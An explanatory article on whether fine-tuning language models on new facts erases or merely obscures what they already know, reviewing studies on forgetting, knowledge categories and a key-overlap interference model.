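# Does fine-tuning a language model on facts damage what it already knows, and when is a frozen model the better probe?

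## How language models store facts and how the facts are tested

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights after each batch to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The network learns facts as a by-product, because it can continue a phrase like "Paris is the capital of" more accurately if its weights hold the answer.

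Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to teach a format, a style of answering or new facts. Pretrained models already hold facts, and after fine-tuning they often give wrong answers to questions they used to get right. The training may have destroyed the facts, but other states of the weights could also produce wrong answers. Telling these states apart requires being clear about what it means for a model to have a fact.

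### Storing a fact and answering with it

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), like many other papers, represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Paris, capital of, France). The usual test is a closed-book question, such as "Which country is Paris the capital of?" The model has no document to read and no search tool, so a right answer has to come from its weights or from a lucky guess.

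A model can memorize a text and still fail to answer questions about it. For example, it may complete the sentence "Abraham Lincoln was born in" but fail when asked which city Lincoln was born in. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this gap in *Physics of Language Models*, using biographies of 100,000 invented people. They pretrained small models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and then asked about the other half. When each biography had appeared in only one wording, the models could reproduce the text but answered almost none of the new questions correctly. Accuracy rose sharply when the biographies had appeared in varied wordings and sentence orders.

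A stored fact is one that the weights hold, whether or not the model produces it when asked. A known fact is one the model answered correctly on a stated test before fine-tuning. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, ask the model each question 20 times, each time after three randomly chosen worked examples, and count a fact as known only if the answers are consistently right. A researcher who asks each question once and takes the most probable answer will get a different list of known facts.

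Large models, like small ones trained on invented people, can store a fact and still fail to answer questions about it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and checked whether it could supply the missing name or date. GPT-5 and Gemini-3, among the strongest models of the time, passed for 95–98% of the facts. Yet without intermediate reasoning, the same models failed to recall 25–33% of them when asked ordinary questions. The scoring explains part of this gap. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two passage-based tasks, but it counted as recalled only if the model correctly answered four separate questions, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. Even so, many of the wrong answers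 were about facts the model had stored.

### A layer as an associative memory

A table of numbers that holds facts can be thought of as an associative memory, a store that returns one item when prompted with another. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) gives the example of Paris bringing the Eiffel Tower to mind, where Paris is the key and the Eiffel Tower is the value it retrieves. For a fact, the key is the subject together with the relation, and the value is the answer.

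Suppose one layer of a network holds two key-value pairs. The first key matches text about Paris as a capital, and its value raises the probability of "France". The second key matches text about Rome as a capital, and its value raises the probability of "Italy". The words "Paris is the capital of" reach the layer as a vector, a list of numbers. This vector matches the first key with a strength of 0.9 and the second with a strength of 0.2, since both keys relate to capitals. The layer adds 0.9 times the first value to 0.2 times the second, which raises the probability of "France" much more than that of "Italy". The weak second match is harmless here, but such overlap is why a change made for one fact can affect another whose key is similar.

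In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, the feed-forward layers (also called multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs) play this role. They alternate with attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work on how these parts cooperate. Early attention layers gather the tokens of a name into a single representation at the name's last token. The feed-forward layers use this representation as a key and add what they store about the person. A late attention layer then selects the item that matches the relation, such as the birthplace, and passes it on to the prediction. On this account, the key is mostly the subject, and the relation is used near the end, so the example above simplifies by lumping them together.

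The evidence for the picture goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), who sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that matched it best. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, and another to text ending in a range of times. In the upper layers, the token that a value favoured most was the next token in the key's best-matching text about 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

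Those keys matched patterns of text, however, which are less specific than facts. A typical input activated hundreds of cells in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every cell in it. The layer therefore doesn't store each fact in a separate cell. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) adds that a layer with one neuron for each fact would waste capacity, and gives a recipe for weights that store a number of facts almost proportional to the number of weights. Many facts share the same weights. The term "associative memory" describes what the layer does as a whole, and most of the recent theory of forgetting uses it in that sense.

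### Changing the weights, or leaving them alone

Fine-tuning comes in two main forms. Full fine-tuning can change every weight of the pretrained model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product the model adds to them. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while the two matrices in a rank-64 LoRA update have about 524,000 in total.

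Removing the matrices that LoRA adds restores the original model exactly. While they are attached, though, the model computes with the sum of the original and added weights, and it may get a fact wrong that it got right with the original weights alone.

A frozen model is one whose own weights stay unchanged while someone tests it. Whatever it gets wrong, the testing did not cause.

### Where "catastrophic forgetting" comes from

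In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen raised the concern that new training wipes out old learning, using a small neural network that learned sums. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment. The network first trained on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it got all of them right. Then it trained on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within five rounds, its score on the old sums had dropped from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the old sums right.

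McCloskey and Cohen used the word "catastrophic" to contrast forgetting in neural networks with forgetting in people. People also forget old material when they learn new material, but gradually, as experiments with word lists had shown in the 1950s. Some interference was to be expected in a network too, but researchers were alarmed by how sudden and complete it was. It also seemed to result from storing everything the network had learned in a single set of weights, which was what allowed it to generalise. The term is now used more loosely. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, introduce it as severe damage to earlier knowledge and skills from continued training, without requiring that the score fall to zero.

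Researchers questioned early on whether the old learning had really gone. French describes a "savings" test, which Hetherington and Seidenberg borrowed from nineteenth-century research on human memory. The test measures how long a network takes to relearn the old material. Networks that seemed to have lost everything often relearned it very quickly, which suggests that much of it was still there. Later work found cases of deeper forgetting.

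### The puzzle

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, ran an experiment that shows how hard such results can be to interpret. Their facts came from the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of biological terms that gives each term an identifier. Mitochondrion, for instance, is GO:0005739. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights, on 400 pairs of terms and identifiers, and held out another 400 for testing. After each of 20 passes through the training data, they checked the model's most probable answer to every question.

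Fine-tuning a model on facts can have three effects. Memorisation is improvement on the facts in the training data. Generalisation is improvement on held-out facts that the model previously got wrong. Degradation is the loss of facts that it previously got right.

Memorisation is the least surprising of these. In a parallel run on 800 pairs from a catalogue of human disease traits, all of them in the training data, the model started with 2.8% correct and had acquired 71.9% by the last pass. Generalisation was rare on the Gene Ontology, where 22 of the 379 held-out facts that the model got wrong at the start became correct. Degradation was common, with the model losing 24 of the 43 pairs it had correct at the start. Of those 43 pairs, 22 were in the training set and 21 were held out, and the held-out facts were much more likely to be lost. These numbers are small, and the criterion was strict,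 since a fact counted as lost if the model got it wrong after any one of the 20 passes, even if the right answer later returned.

A low final score on the held-out questions does not by itself show that training damaged the model. Before any training, the model answered only 21 of the 400 questions correctly, or about 5%. Even if every gain had lasted and no known fact had been lost, it would have answered fewer than 11% correctly.

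There are three explanations for a poor held-out score.

- Erasure: the new training overwrote the stored facts, which are gone from the weights.
- Loss of access, or spurious forgetting: the facts are still stored, but the model no longer gives them as its answers.
- Hard-coded facts: each fact is a separate association, so nothing in the trained facts could have supplied the answers to the held-out ones.

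Erasure and loss of access would each explain why a model fails to recall a fact after fine-tuning that it knew before. The hard-coded account concerns facts the model never knew, and it involves no damage. All three accounts could hold in the same test, each for different facts.

The hard-coded account is very plausible for identifiers, because knowing the number for mitochondrion doesn't help a model work out the number for nucleus, GO:0005634. Other facts can be inferred, meaning that the model can produce them from other facts or regularities without having been taught them. For example, in the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li invented, the city where a person works depends on where their employer has its headquarters, so a model that has learned where one employee of a company works could infer the city for the next.

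The rare gains on held-out terms are also hard to interpret. They were concentrated among about 40 terms for which the untuned model had already given the right identifier at least once when Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi sampled 50 random answers. For these terms, training may have made a weakly stored fact easier to recall, rather than enabling the model to infer a new one.

What the same split into trained and held-out halves tests depends on what the model saw in pretraining. In the biography experiments, pretraining had covered the people in both halves, and fine-tuning only had to teach the model how to answer questions. A low score on the held-out half therefore suggests that the model has trouble retrieving stored text, whereas on the Gene Ontology it may mean only that the facts were never in the model.

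### Ways to question a frozen model

To find out what a model stored before fine-tuning, researchers have to examine it with its weights unchanged. Any procedure for doing this is a probe, and four kinds are common.

- A plain prompt is the question by itself, which the researcher may put once or sample many times.
- A few-shot prompt places a few solved examples before the question, to show the form of answer wanted.
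- A trained prompt is a short sequence of input vectors that the researcher optimises on example questions and then puts in front of each test question.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier, a weighted sum with a threshold, that the researcher trains on the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text.

Plain and few-shot prompts can detect only what the model will output, but a linear probe can also detect facts that the model doesn't output. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe to judge from the model's activations whether a proposed answer was correct. For some questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Because trained prompts and linear probes both learn from examples, researchers have to keep the facts being tested out of those examples.

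## The evidence that fine-tuning damages known facts

If a model answers a question correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterward, that alone is weak evidence of damage to its knowledge, because fine-tuning also changes how the model responds to questions in general. Since 2021, researchers have addressed this problem increasingly carefully, first by improving the test and later by controlling which facts they trained the model on.

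### Early results on BERT and on edited models

Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021), in *BERTnesia*, tested whether fine-tuning caused facts to be lost from BERT, a 12-layer model that Google released in 2018. BERT's main training task was to fill in words hidden from a text, so they could test its knowledge by hiding the answer in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is Berlin". They used about 52,000 such sentences from four collections. They compared the original BERT with several fine-tuned versions, including two trained to find the answer to a question in a given passage and one trained to rank passages by relevance to a search query.

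BERT's decoder turns the last layer's activations into a prediction of the hidden word. Fine-tuning changes the activations, so the old decoder might produce wrong words even for facts the model still stored. To avoid this, the researchers froze each model and trained a new decoder for each of its 12 layers, using passages from Wikipedia. Checking every layer mattered because even the original BERT had facts in its middle layers that its last layer did not output. Given the sentence "Rocky Balboa was born in Philadelphia" with the city hidden, the decoder for layer 10 predicted Philadelphia, but the decoder for the last layer ranked it 26th.

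A fact counted as forgotten if at least one layer of the original BERT gave the right answer and no layer of the fine-tuned model did. All five fine-tuned models that were compared fact by fact had forgotten some. On average across the four collections, the ranking model had lost 35% of BERT's facts, and the two question-answering models 53% and 55%.

Wallat and colleagues also checked whether these models had simply become worse at filling in hidden words. They measured each model's loss on ordinary text with hidden words, where a lower loss means better predictions. BERT scored 2.12. The question-answering models scored 2.78 and 2.93, so part of their apparent forgetting may be a decline in the skill the test depends on. But the ranking model scored 2.06, slightly better than BERT. Two further models, which had only continued BERT's hidden-word training on new text, scored 1.76 and 1.93.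 Both were clearly better than BERT at the task, so a decline in skill cannot explain why they had lost 24% and 42% of its facts.

The same models also gained facts. The one that lost 24% gained new facts equal to 22% of BERT's total, so its net loss was small. Some of this turnover may involve facts that BERT only just got right, where a small change in the weights can change the answer.

Even a very small amount of fine-tuning can cause such turnover. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) studied how to change a model's answer to one question without changing its other predictions. As a baseline, they fine-tuned all layers on the single new answer until the model gave it, for at most 100 steps. A BERT model that judged claims true or false kept 87% of its other predictions, while a BART model that wrote out answers to questions kept only 68%.

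These percentages include predictions that were wrong to begin with. Accuracy on the two tasks fell by only 2.25% and 4.5% of its original level, so most of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, or been new errors offset by corrections elsewhere. Updating only the first layer preserved more of the other predictions, 99% and 91%. But on the true-or-false task, the model then gave the new answer for only 42% of rewordings of the edited claim, compared with 96% when all layers were updated.

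### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Neither study separated training on facts the model already knew from training on facts new to it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) focused on this distinction in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions about facts from Wikidata, an open database.

They sorted the facts with a test they devised called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with a different set of four solved examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to place each fact in one of four categories.

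| Category | Result before fine-tuning | Example question and answer | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is right for all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is right for some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | 23% |
| Weakly known | The most probable answer is never right, but a sampled answer sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | 17% |
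| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | 36% |

The model could still store a fact labelled unknown, but the label was reliable in practice. After fine-tuning on other facts, the model correctly answered at most 3.2% of the test questions labelled unknown.

Gekhman and colleagues then built equal-sized training sets with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on facts outside the training data. Models trained on more unknown facts had lower test accuracy, and longer training widened the gap.

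This result might only reflect a shortage of useful examples, because in a set of fixed size every unknown fact takes the place of a known one. To check, the researchers deleted the unknown facts from each set and trained on what remained. If they stopped training after 5 to 10 passes, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the deletion made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the models that had trained on unknown facts did much worse than those that had not. At the early stopping point, the models had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, so the harm appeared as they learned the new facts.

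They summarised the relationship in an equation fitted to the results of all the training runs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a fraction of the whole training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If the training set is half known and half unknown, a model that has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones should score 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown half as well, its score should fall by 4.15 points. When a model was trained on this mix, its accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% at the end. Both scores were somewhat higher than the equation predicts, but the 4.2-point drop was almost exactly the predicted size.

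Overall accuracy understates the damage to the facts that the model had known best. When the training set consisted entirely of unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% by the end of training. With an equally large training set of highly known facts, it fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%. Prolonged training on only new facts is an extreme case, however. When the training set mixed the categories in their natural proportions, accuracy on highly known facts fell only from 98.0% to 95.5%.

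Learning unknown examples also lowered accuracy on seven relations, or kinds of fact, that the researchers had kept out of training, though by less. Training on where places are located could therefore produce errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a habit of answering without support from its stored knowledge. If that is right, some of the wrong answers come from a change in behaviour, and the stored facts may be intact.

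With the answers to the unknown training questions replaced by "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model still answered stayed at 61.8% from the early stopping point to the end of training. The model answered slightly fewer questions by the end, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 36% to 34%. With the real answers in place, that share fell further, from 43.0% to 38.8%, which suggests that most of the harm came from learning the new answers and not from seeing unfamiliar questions.

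### Training with and without new facts

That study tested only PaLM 2-S. Kaplan and colleagues recreated the experiment with open models, mainly the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Their facts covered four relations, including a place's country and a creative work's original language. They used only the two ends of the SliCK scale, with 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones in the training set. The test set had highly known facts that were left out of fine-tuning.

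During the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Held-out accuracy then fell to 78% as the model began to learn the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When Kaplan and colleagues repeated the training with only the known facts, there was no such decline, and held-out accuracy finished at 96%. Two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, showed a similar difference, ending at about 85–86% with unknown facts in the training data and 95–97% without them.

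The comparison is persuasive because both runs used the same test facts, format and starting model. Neither fine-tuning itself nor practice at answering questions lowered the score. But the comparison does not show why training on new facts does harm. Training on known facts probably changes the weights much less, because the model already gives the right answers high probability. Further experiments in the same paper suggest that the similarity between the new subjects and the old ones is responsible.

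In the small Qwen model, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the held-out "maybe known" facts by about 21 points, from 64% to 43%, compared with 13 points for highly known ones. The model answered about 15–17% of weakly known facts correctly before fine-tuning, about 14% after training that included unknown facts, and only 4–5% after training on known facts alone. Leaving out unknown facts therefore protected what the model already answered reliably, but not what it could only just recall. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts may have made the harder ones less accessible.

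Researchers can only estimate which facts were in a commercially pretrained model's training data. Zucchet and colleagues removed this uncertainty by pretraining a small model, with 44 million weights, on biographies of 64,000 invented people. When they fine-tuned it on biographies of new people, its performance on the original ones collapsed within the first few hundred steps, when it had learned very little about the new people. The collapse was worse when there were more new people.

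Replay, which mixes some of the old biographies into the new training data, reduced the final loss and helped the model recover old facts, but it did not prevent the initial collapse.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested fine-tuning without new people. Pretraining covered 128,000 people, and 8,000 "celebrities" among them appeared more often than the rest. The model learned the celebrities well but had only about half of the others' details right. Fine-tuning it on those less familiar people raised its accuracy on them from 50% to nearly 70%, without the rapid collapse that new people caused. This addresses a weakness in the known-only run of Kaplan and colleagues, where the model had little to learn. It appears to matter whether the model has already formed some association with the subject.

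Together with the work on real facts, this is good evidence that learning new facts causes models to give wrong answers to questions they used to get right. It also makes the losses in the Gene Ontology run less surprising, since the model initially got 378 of the 400 training pairs wrong.

### How much ordinary fine-tuning loses

The size of the loss varies widely with the training data and method, and some of the largest losses come from small updates. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA and used a test like SliCK to track 21,036 facts, 2,732 of which were highly known to the model before training. After training on one new fact, 5 of the highly known facts became unknown, meaning that the model now failed with each of ten prompts. After training on ten new facts, 409 became unknown.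 In a run with 500 new facts and ten known facts added for each, 1,134 became unknown, or about 42% of the highly known facts.

Training on 100 new facts with nothing added made the model lose 314 highly known facts, fewer than it lost after training on ten, so the damage did not simply grow with the number of new facts. Adding known facts to the training data did not reliably reduce the number lost either. Because these were LoRA updates, all of the lost facts remained in the base model.

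Ordinary fine-tuning data rarely consists of lists of unfamiliar facts. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) examined almost 30 pairs of models before and after common kinds of further training, such as training to follow instructions, write code or reason step by step. It counted the questions on 12 public benchmarks that went from right to wrong, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others in an average score.

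Because the questions were multiple choice, Harmon and colleagues also had to allow for lucky guesses. If a model gets 20% of four-option questions wrong, and all those errors come from guessing, it has probably guessed right on about another 7%. Some of those correct guesses will become errors at the next test even if no knowledge is lost. The researchers estimated how many such changes to expect and subtracted them.

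After this correction, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and well below what they had expected from earlier research on training models on one task after another. Larger models generally forgot less. But forgetting spiked after instruction training in the categories they labelled culture and knowledge, which are closest to the facts at issue here. Some models trained heavily on a narrow range of data, such as code, forgot much more across categories.

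Kaplan and colleagues found a similarly modest effect when they fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level in any of their runs. But part of that peak came from the model getting better at answering questions, and the final score was only 2.6 points below the starting one. The 2.6-point drop is the better measure of how much worse the model became, while the 7.4-point gap is better for judging what it could have retained.

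### Why a wrong answer does not show that a fact is gone

All of these studies, apart from the layer-by-layer decoders in *BERTnesia*, rely mainly on the model's outputs. A model gives the answer that scores highest, so a stored answer can stop being the output in two ways. Suppose a model gives "Italy" a score of 5 and "Greece" a score of 3 when asked which country Milan is in. Fine-tuning could weaken the stored association, so that Italy drops to 2, or it could leave Italy at 5 and raise Greece to 6. In both cases the model answers "Greece" and accuracy falls by the same amount.

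Something like the second case seems to have happened in the LoRA experiments. After training on ten new facts, the model began to favour a few answers across many different questions. One of them, the French town of Alençon, appeared 9,393 times, compared with 661 for the original model's most frequent answer. In the run where the model no longer answered 409 highly known facts correctly, these overused answers accounted for 29% of the errors. Training that made a few answers more likely could produce such errors without removing anything the model had stored.

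Changes in style can have the same effect on a score. Harmon and colleagues found that some models wrapped their answers in code or gave a number where the test asked for a letter. They warn that a drop in their measure does not necessarily mean a model has lost the underlying information. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, studied fine-tuning on specialised text and found that most of the change in a model's probabilities came from shifts in topic and style, with learning facts accounting for only a small part.

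Even a decoder trained on inner layers can miss a fact that remains in an unfamiliar form after fine-tuning, so the losses reported in *BERTnesia* do not prove that fine-tuning erased the facts either.

Zucchet and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had upset the attention patterns that gather a name and pick out the relevant detail, which would have made intact facts hard to retrieve. These patterns hardly changed. They then trained a tiny network with one hidden layer and no attention on 8,192 key-value pairs, and it showed much the same collapse when it had to learn new pairs. Both results suggest that the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers, where the facts are stored.

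Changes in those layers don't necessarily erase facts. At its worst, the biography model's loss on the original people was almost as high as that of a model with no knowledge of individuals, but the model still got some of their details right. In related runs, where the model trained on one group of people after another, its performance on an earlier group sometimes improved again without any replay of that group's data.

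Palit and colleagues showed this recovery much more clearly. They fine-tuned a model on new facts alone, and its recall of the old ones collapsed, returned as the same training continued, and then declined more slowly. The new facts could not have supplied the old answers, so the weights still held at least the recovered facts while the model was getting them wrong.

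## Why learning new facts can disturb old ones

Kaplan and colleagues traced a 15-point fall on old facts to learning new ones. To explain how learning where one town lies can change a model's answer about another, they tested three hypotheses.

### Three hypotheses

The behavioural hypothesis is that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer regardless of what it knows and to rely less on the facts it has stored. This could happen because every training example rewards the model for giving an answer, even when it knows nothing about the subject. If the hypothesis is right, unknown facts should do about the same damage whatever their subjects look like.

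The capacity hypothesis is that a model's weights can hold only so much information, so a model near the limit can learn new facts only by displacing old ones. If this is right, the damage should spread widely over the old facts and grow with the number of new ones.

The structural hypothesis, called interference, is that an update made for one subject's key also acts on similar keys. If so, new facts should mainly damage old facts about similar subjects.

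The behavioural hypothesis had some earlier support. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that models' wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data. But those are questions the models could not have answered anyway, so the result does not explain why a model loses facts it knew.

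All three hypotheses could be partly true, but they predict different results when the number of new facts and their similarity to old ones vary separately.

### A million invented places

Kaplan and colleagues used a single question, "Which country is X located in?", with two kinds of invented places. For the first kind, they made realistic names by cutting real place names into tokens and recombining them, so that Bergamo and Pasadena gave "Bergadena". They discarded any result that matched a real place. The second kind had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each invented place a real country at random and used the same training procedure for both kinds.

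The experiment used 1,000 to 1,000,000 new places. In every run, the model learned all of them and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly. But name-like places lowered accuracy on real places outside the training data by several points even in small numbers, and a million of them lowered it by 39 points from its highest value during training. Identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale.

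In a graded version of the test, with 10,000 new places per run, Kaplan and colleagues created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's representations of the invented places and of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

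| New places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The similarities in the table come from the model's last layer, but the four kinds ranked in the same order in all but the earliest layers. These measurements come from the untuned model, so fine-tuning cannot have created the pattern.

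These results count heavily against the simple forms of the first two hypotheses. The model had as many unknown facts to meet and store in the identifier runs as in the name-like runs, yet it lost far less. The comparison does not rule out a subtler behavioural explanation, in which the model might learn to guess only on strings that begin with "Loc_", as all the identifiers do. The intermediate names make this less likely, because the damage rose in steps with similarity.

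The experiment doesn't show which kind of similarity causes the harm. Name-like places resemble real ones in the model's representations, but they also share tokens with them, and replacing tokens reduces both kinds of similarity. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the shared tokens. In its theory of a one-layer transformer, the model stores a fact as separate associations between each token of the text and the possible answers. Training only on new facts then shifts the associations of any shared token toward the new answers. A test with invented names that resembled city names but shared no tokens with them would help distinguish the two explanations.

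In runs with a million places, Kaplan and colleagues also replaced the real countries used as answers with invented country names or random labels. Name-like places caused a drop of 38 to 41 points whatever the answers were, and identifiers caused a drop of about 4. But the choice of answers can matter in other settings. When Palit and colleagues changed only the set of answers used in the new facts, performance on the old facts declined along a different course.

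The model's representations of real places moved further when the new places had similar names. Kaplan and colleagues measured this movement in a middle layer as one minus the cosine similarity between a place's representations before and after training. This distance rose to about 5% in the first pass through the data for both kinds of new place, probably because the model was learning the question format. It stayed there when the new places had identifiers but reached about 11% when they had similar names. In that run, the real places also moved relative to one another, so a shift common to all old facts cannot explain the whole change.

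### How one new fact changes an old answer

To explain why similarity should matter, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's store of facts as one matrix, W. They take this form of associative memory from Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. Each subject has a key vector k, and each answer has a vector u. Multiplying every number in u by every number in k gives a matrix, written u kᵀ, that stores one fact. The memory is the sum of these matrices:

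W = u(Italy) k(Milan)ᵀ + u(Japan) k(Osaka)ᵀ + …

To look up a place, the model multiplies W by the place's key and compares the result with each answer's vector:

score of answer y for place x = u(y)ᵀ W k(x)

As in the earlier example of Paris and Rome, each stored fact contributes to the score in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the key in the question. The overlap is the dot product of the two keys, which equals their cosine similarity if both have length one.

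Now suppose the model trains on the new fact that Bergadena is in Greece. One step of ordinary training changes the memory by

ΔW = η (u(Greece) − ū) k(Bergadena)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The vector ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer for Bergadena. If the model's first guess was Italy, ū lies close to u(Italy), and the step pushes toward Greece and away from Italy.

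The change has the same form as a stored fact, an answer vector times a key, and it goes into the same matrix. Multiplying it by Milan's key gives its effect on the old fact:

change in the score of y for Milan = η [u(y) · (u(Greece) − ū)] × [k(Bergadena) · k(Milan)]

The first factor, the answer term, sets the strength of the push and does not depend on Milan. The second factor, the overlap between the two keys, sets how much of the push reaches Milan. An identifier paired with Greece can produce just as strong a push, but if its key barely overlaps with Milan's, the model's answer for Milan hardly changes.

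In the earlier invented example, Milan's scores were 5 for Italy and 3 for Greece. If the answer term raises Greece's score by 0.5 per step at full overlap, then at an overlap of 0.7 each step adds 0.35, and the model would answer "Greece" for Milan after six steps. At an overlap of 0.1, each step adds 0.05, and the same change would take more than forty steps.

The answer term also depends on how surprising the new answer is. When the model already gives Greece a high probability for Bergadena, ū is close to u(Greece) and the push is weak. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) used 1,320 unusual texts to study how a newly learned fact can turn up in a model's responses to unrelated prompts. The probability the model gave a text's key words before training predicted how strongly this happened, which fits the account here. Prompts that look unrelated to a reader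 may still have keys that partly overlap.

A model that gets an old fact wrong sometimes answers with material from a newer one. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that learned facts in twenty successive rounds by training repeatedly on a single statement of each. Among the facts for which it then failed every strict question, 225 of its 327 wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. Such errors would occur if later training made a newer answer more likely than the older one.

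### Many new facts together

If every new place were in Greece, the pushes on Milan would simply add up. With many different countries they partly cancel, and the total behaves like a walk with steps in random directions, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. Kaplan and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the variance of the total disturbance is at most proportional to η²S/d. Here d is the number of entries in a key, and

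S = number of new facts × their mean squared overlap with the old fact's key

The overlap is squared because each push's variance depends on the square of its size, and the variances of uncorrelated pushes add. The typical disturbance is the square root of the variance, so it grows with η√(S/d).

Whether the model forgets a fact also depends on the fact's margin, m, which is the difference between the score of the right answer and that of its nearest competitor before fine-tuning. The chance of forgetting falls as the ratio m / (η√(S/d)) rises, so the model is more likely to forget a fact when the margin is smaller, when there are more new facts, or when their overlap is greater.

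Suppose a model learns 100 new facts, each with an overlap of 0.7 with an old fact's key. The sum S is 100 × 0.49, or 49. If the overlap is 0.1, S is 100 × 0.01, or 1. The typical disturbance scales with the square root of S, so it is seven times as large in the first case. It would take 4,900 new facts with an overlap of 0.1 to produce the same typical disturbance as the 100 facts with an overlap of 0.7. An old fact with twice the margin could withstand an S four times as large at the same risk.

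This agrees with the main results, in which the losses from name-like places grew steeply with their number. A million identifiers caused little loss, as expected if their effective overlap is very small. The margin would also explain why "maybe known" facts were damaged more than highly known ones in the earlier experiment.

### Where the account simplifies

The derivation relies on several idealisations:

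- The keys stay fixed during fine-tuning. In the experiment they moved, by about 11% with name-like places.
- Each new fact contributes one small, separate step. Real training takes many steps, and each one starts from weights that the earlier steps have changed.
- All the new facts have different answers, and none of them shares the old fact's answer. In the experiment, up to a million places shared a limited list of countries, so many pushes went in the same direction. Kaplan and colleagues argue that repeated answers enlarge the disturbance but leave its dependence on S intact.
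- The answer vectors point in random directions, and the total disturbance follows a bell curve. The second assumption is a heuristic, not something they prove.
- One matrix holds all the facts. A real model spreads them over many layers, although an extension of the derivation to several matrices gives the same ordering.

For these reasons, Kaplan and colleagues use the formula to predict which of two cases will show more forgetting, not how many points a model will lose.

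The similarities in the table also cannot be used directly as the overlaps in the formula. A million identifiers with an overlap of 0.45 would give an S of about 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places with an overlap of 0.71 would give about 5,000. The identifiers should then have disturbed old facts about six times as much as the names, but old facts lost at most 4 points with the identifiers and 10.3 with the names. Much of the measured similarity evidently does not contribute to interference.

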